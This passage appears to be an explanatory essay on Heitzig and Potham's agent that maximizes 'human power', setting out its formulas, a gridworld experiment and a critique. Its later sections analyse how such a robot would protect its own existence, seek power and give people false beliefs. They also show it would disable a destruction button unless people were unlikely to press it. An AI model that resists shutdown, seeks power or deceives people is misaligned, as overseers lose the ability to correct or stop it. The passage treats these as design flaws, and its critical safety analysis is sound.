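In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham treat a possible goal g as a set of world states in which a person would consider it attained. The person's capability C(s, g) is 1 if the goal holds in the present state s, and 0 if the process has ended without the goal holding. Otherwise it is the expected capability in the next state, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. Capability is therefore the probability that the person reaches the goal, discounted for delay. The robot calculates it from a model of how people with each goal would behave, including their mistakes.

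A person's power, measured in bits, combines these capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)², summed over all possible goals g.

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits, as if there were no choice. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes the person can reliably bring about. Heitzig and Potham prove that their requirements lead to a formula of this form with an exponent above 1, and argue that 2 is a natural value.

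The power of several people is combined by

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h(s)), summed over all people h,

where ξ determines how much inequality matters. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham set ξ = 1 to protect each person's last choice between two options. If two people have one bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses that bit, that person's term alone is 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains.

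Another formula adds up present and future power, with penalties for risk and for sacrificing power in one period for power in another. The robot then chooses an action at random, with probability proportional to the action's score raised to a fixed exponent. In the 2025 experiment the exponent was 5, so an action with half the expected loss of another was 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be chosen. As with SatisfIA's softmin rule, the randomness is partly a safeguard in case the measure misses something important.

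The experiment used a small grid where a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This shows that an agent can be useful without being given a task or knowing the person's goal, but the grid offered few opportunities for harm. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people in settings where safety matters.

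They also calculated what such a robot would do in simple situations. It would offer people a limited menu, because too many options lead to mistakes. Under one plausible assumption about human error, the best number of options is about 19. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot would ask for confirmation twice before obeying.

### What remains of the aspiration-based programme

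The newer agent still has an explicit world model and a hand-written decision rule. In a small world without loops, it calculates its values backwards from the final states, as the earlier planners do. It still relies on random choice to protect against errors in its criteria and avoids any formula for what people want.

An agent designed to increase human power no longer has a target, so it is no longer guaranteed to meet a goal and stop there. A household can ask its robot for four apples in expectation only by giving a command that the robot obeys because obeying increases the household's power. The robot also always prefers more human power, because no level counts as enough.

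This is hard to reconcile with the project's original ban on maximizing a proxy for utility. Heitzig and Potham call power essential for wellbeing and hope to promote it by increasing power, so power looks very much like a proxy. Softness limits the damage from errors in the measure, but the preference is already strong with an exponent of 5.

One such error follows from the 2026 requirements, which make the measure neutral between goals and make power additive when two choices don't affect each other. Suppose a person can choose among 1,000 paint colours and can also choose whether to have children, and neither choice affects anything else. Losing the choice about children reduces their power by one bit. Losing 500 of the colours does too, so the robot treats the two losses as equal. Neutrality means the designers don't have to decide which goals matter, but most people would say that some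 matter more than others.

The robot may also seek power. Heitzig and Potham expect it to protect its own existence, because people can do less without it. If it does research and shares the results, it may gain more power than the people it works for, since it may understand findings that they don't. It might even give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that helped those people achieve more of their goals.

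The clearest conflict concerns a button that destroys the robot. Suppose one person can attain eight goals with the robot's help and two without it. An active button adds a ninth goal, destroying the robot. In a simplified calculation with the remaining exponents set to 1, the robot compares the expected value of 1 divided by the number of attainable goals at some later time, and prefers the lower value. Without the button this is 1/8. With the button it is

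p · 1/2 + (1 − p) · 1/9,

where p is the probability that the person has used it by then. The robot leaves the button active only if p is below about 3.6%. So it would allow people to destroy it mainly when it expects them not to. Heitzig and Potham reach the same conclusion in general terms. They expect the robot to leave a pause button active more readily, but it might disable even that if it considered itself very helpful.

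An aspiration-based agent has no comparable reason to resist once its target is safely within reach, so it could still use human power, the measure from the older design. A household could set a target for the apples, and the agent could use human power to choose among the ways of meeting it. Human power couldn't be another metric with its own range, because it depends on what the agent will do later. The planners need each change in a metric to depend only on the state, the action and the next state. Human power could instead serve as a farsighted safety criterion, like the variance of the Total, if the agent worked out its later decisions first.
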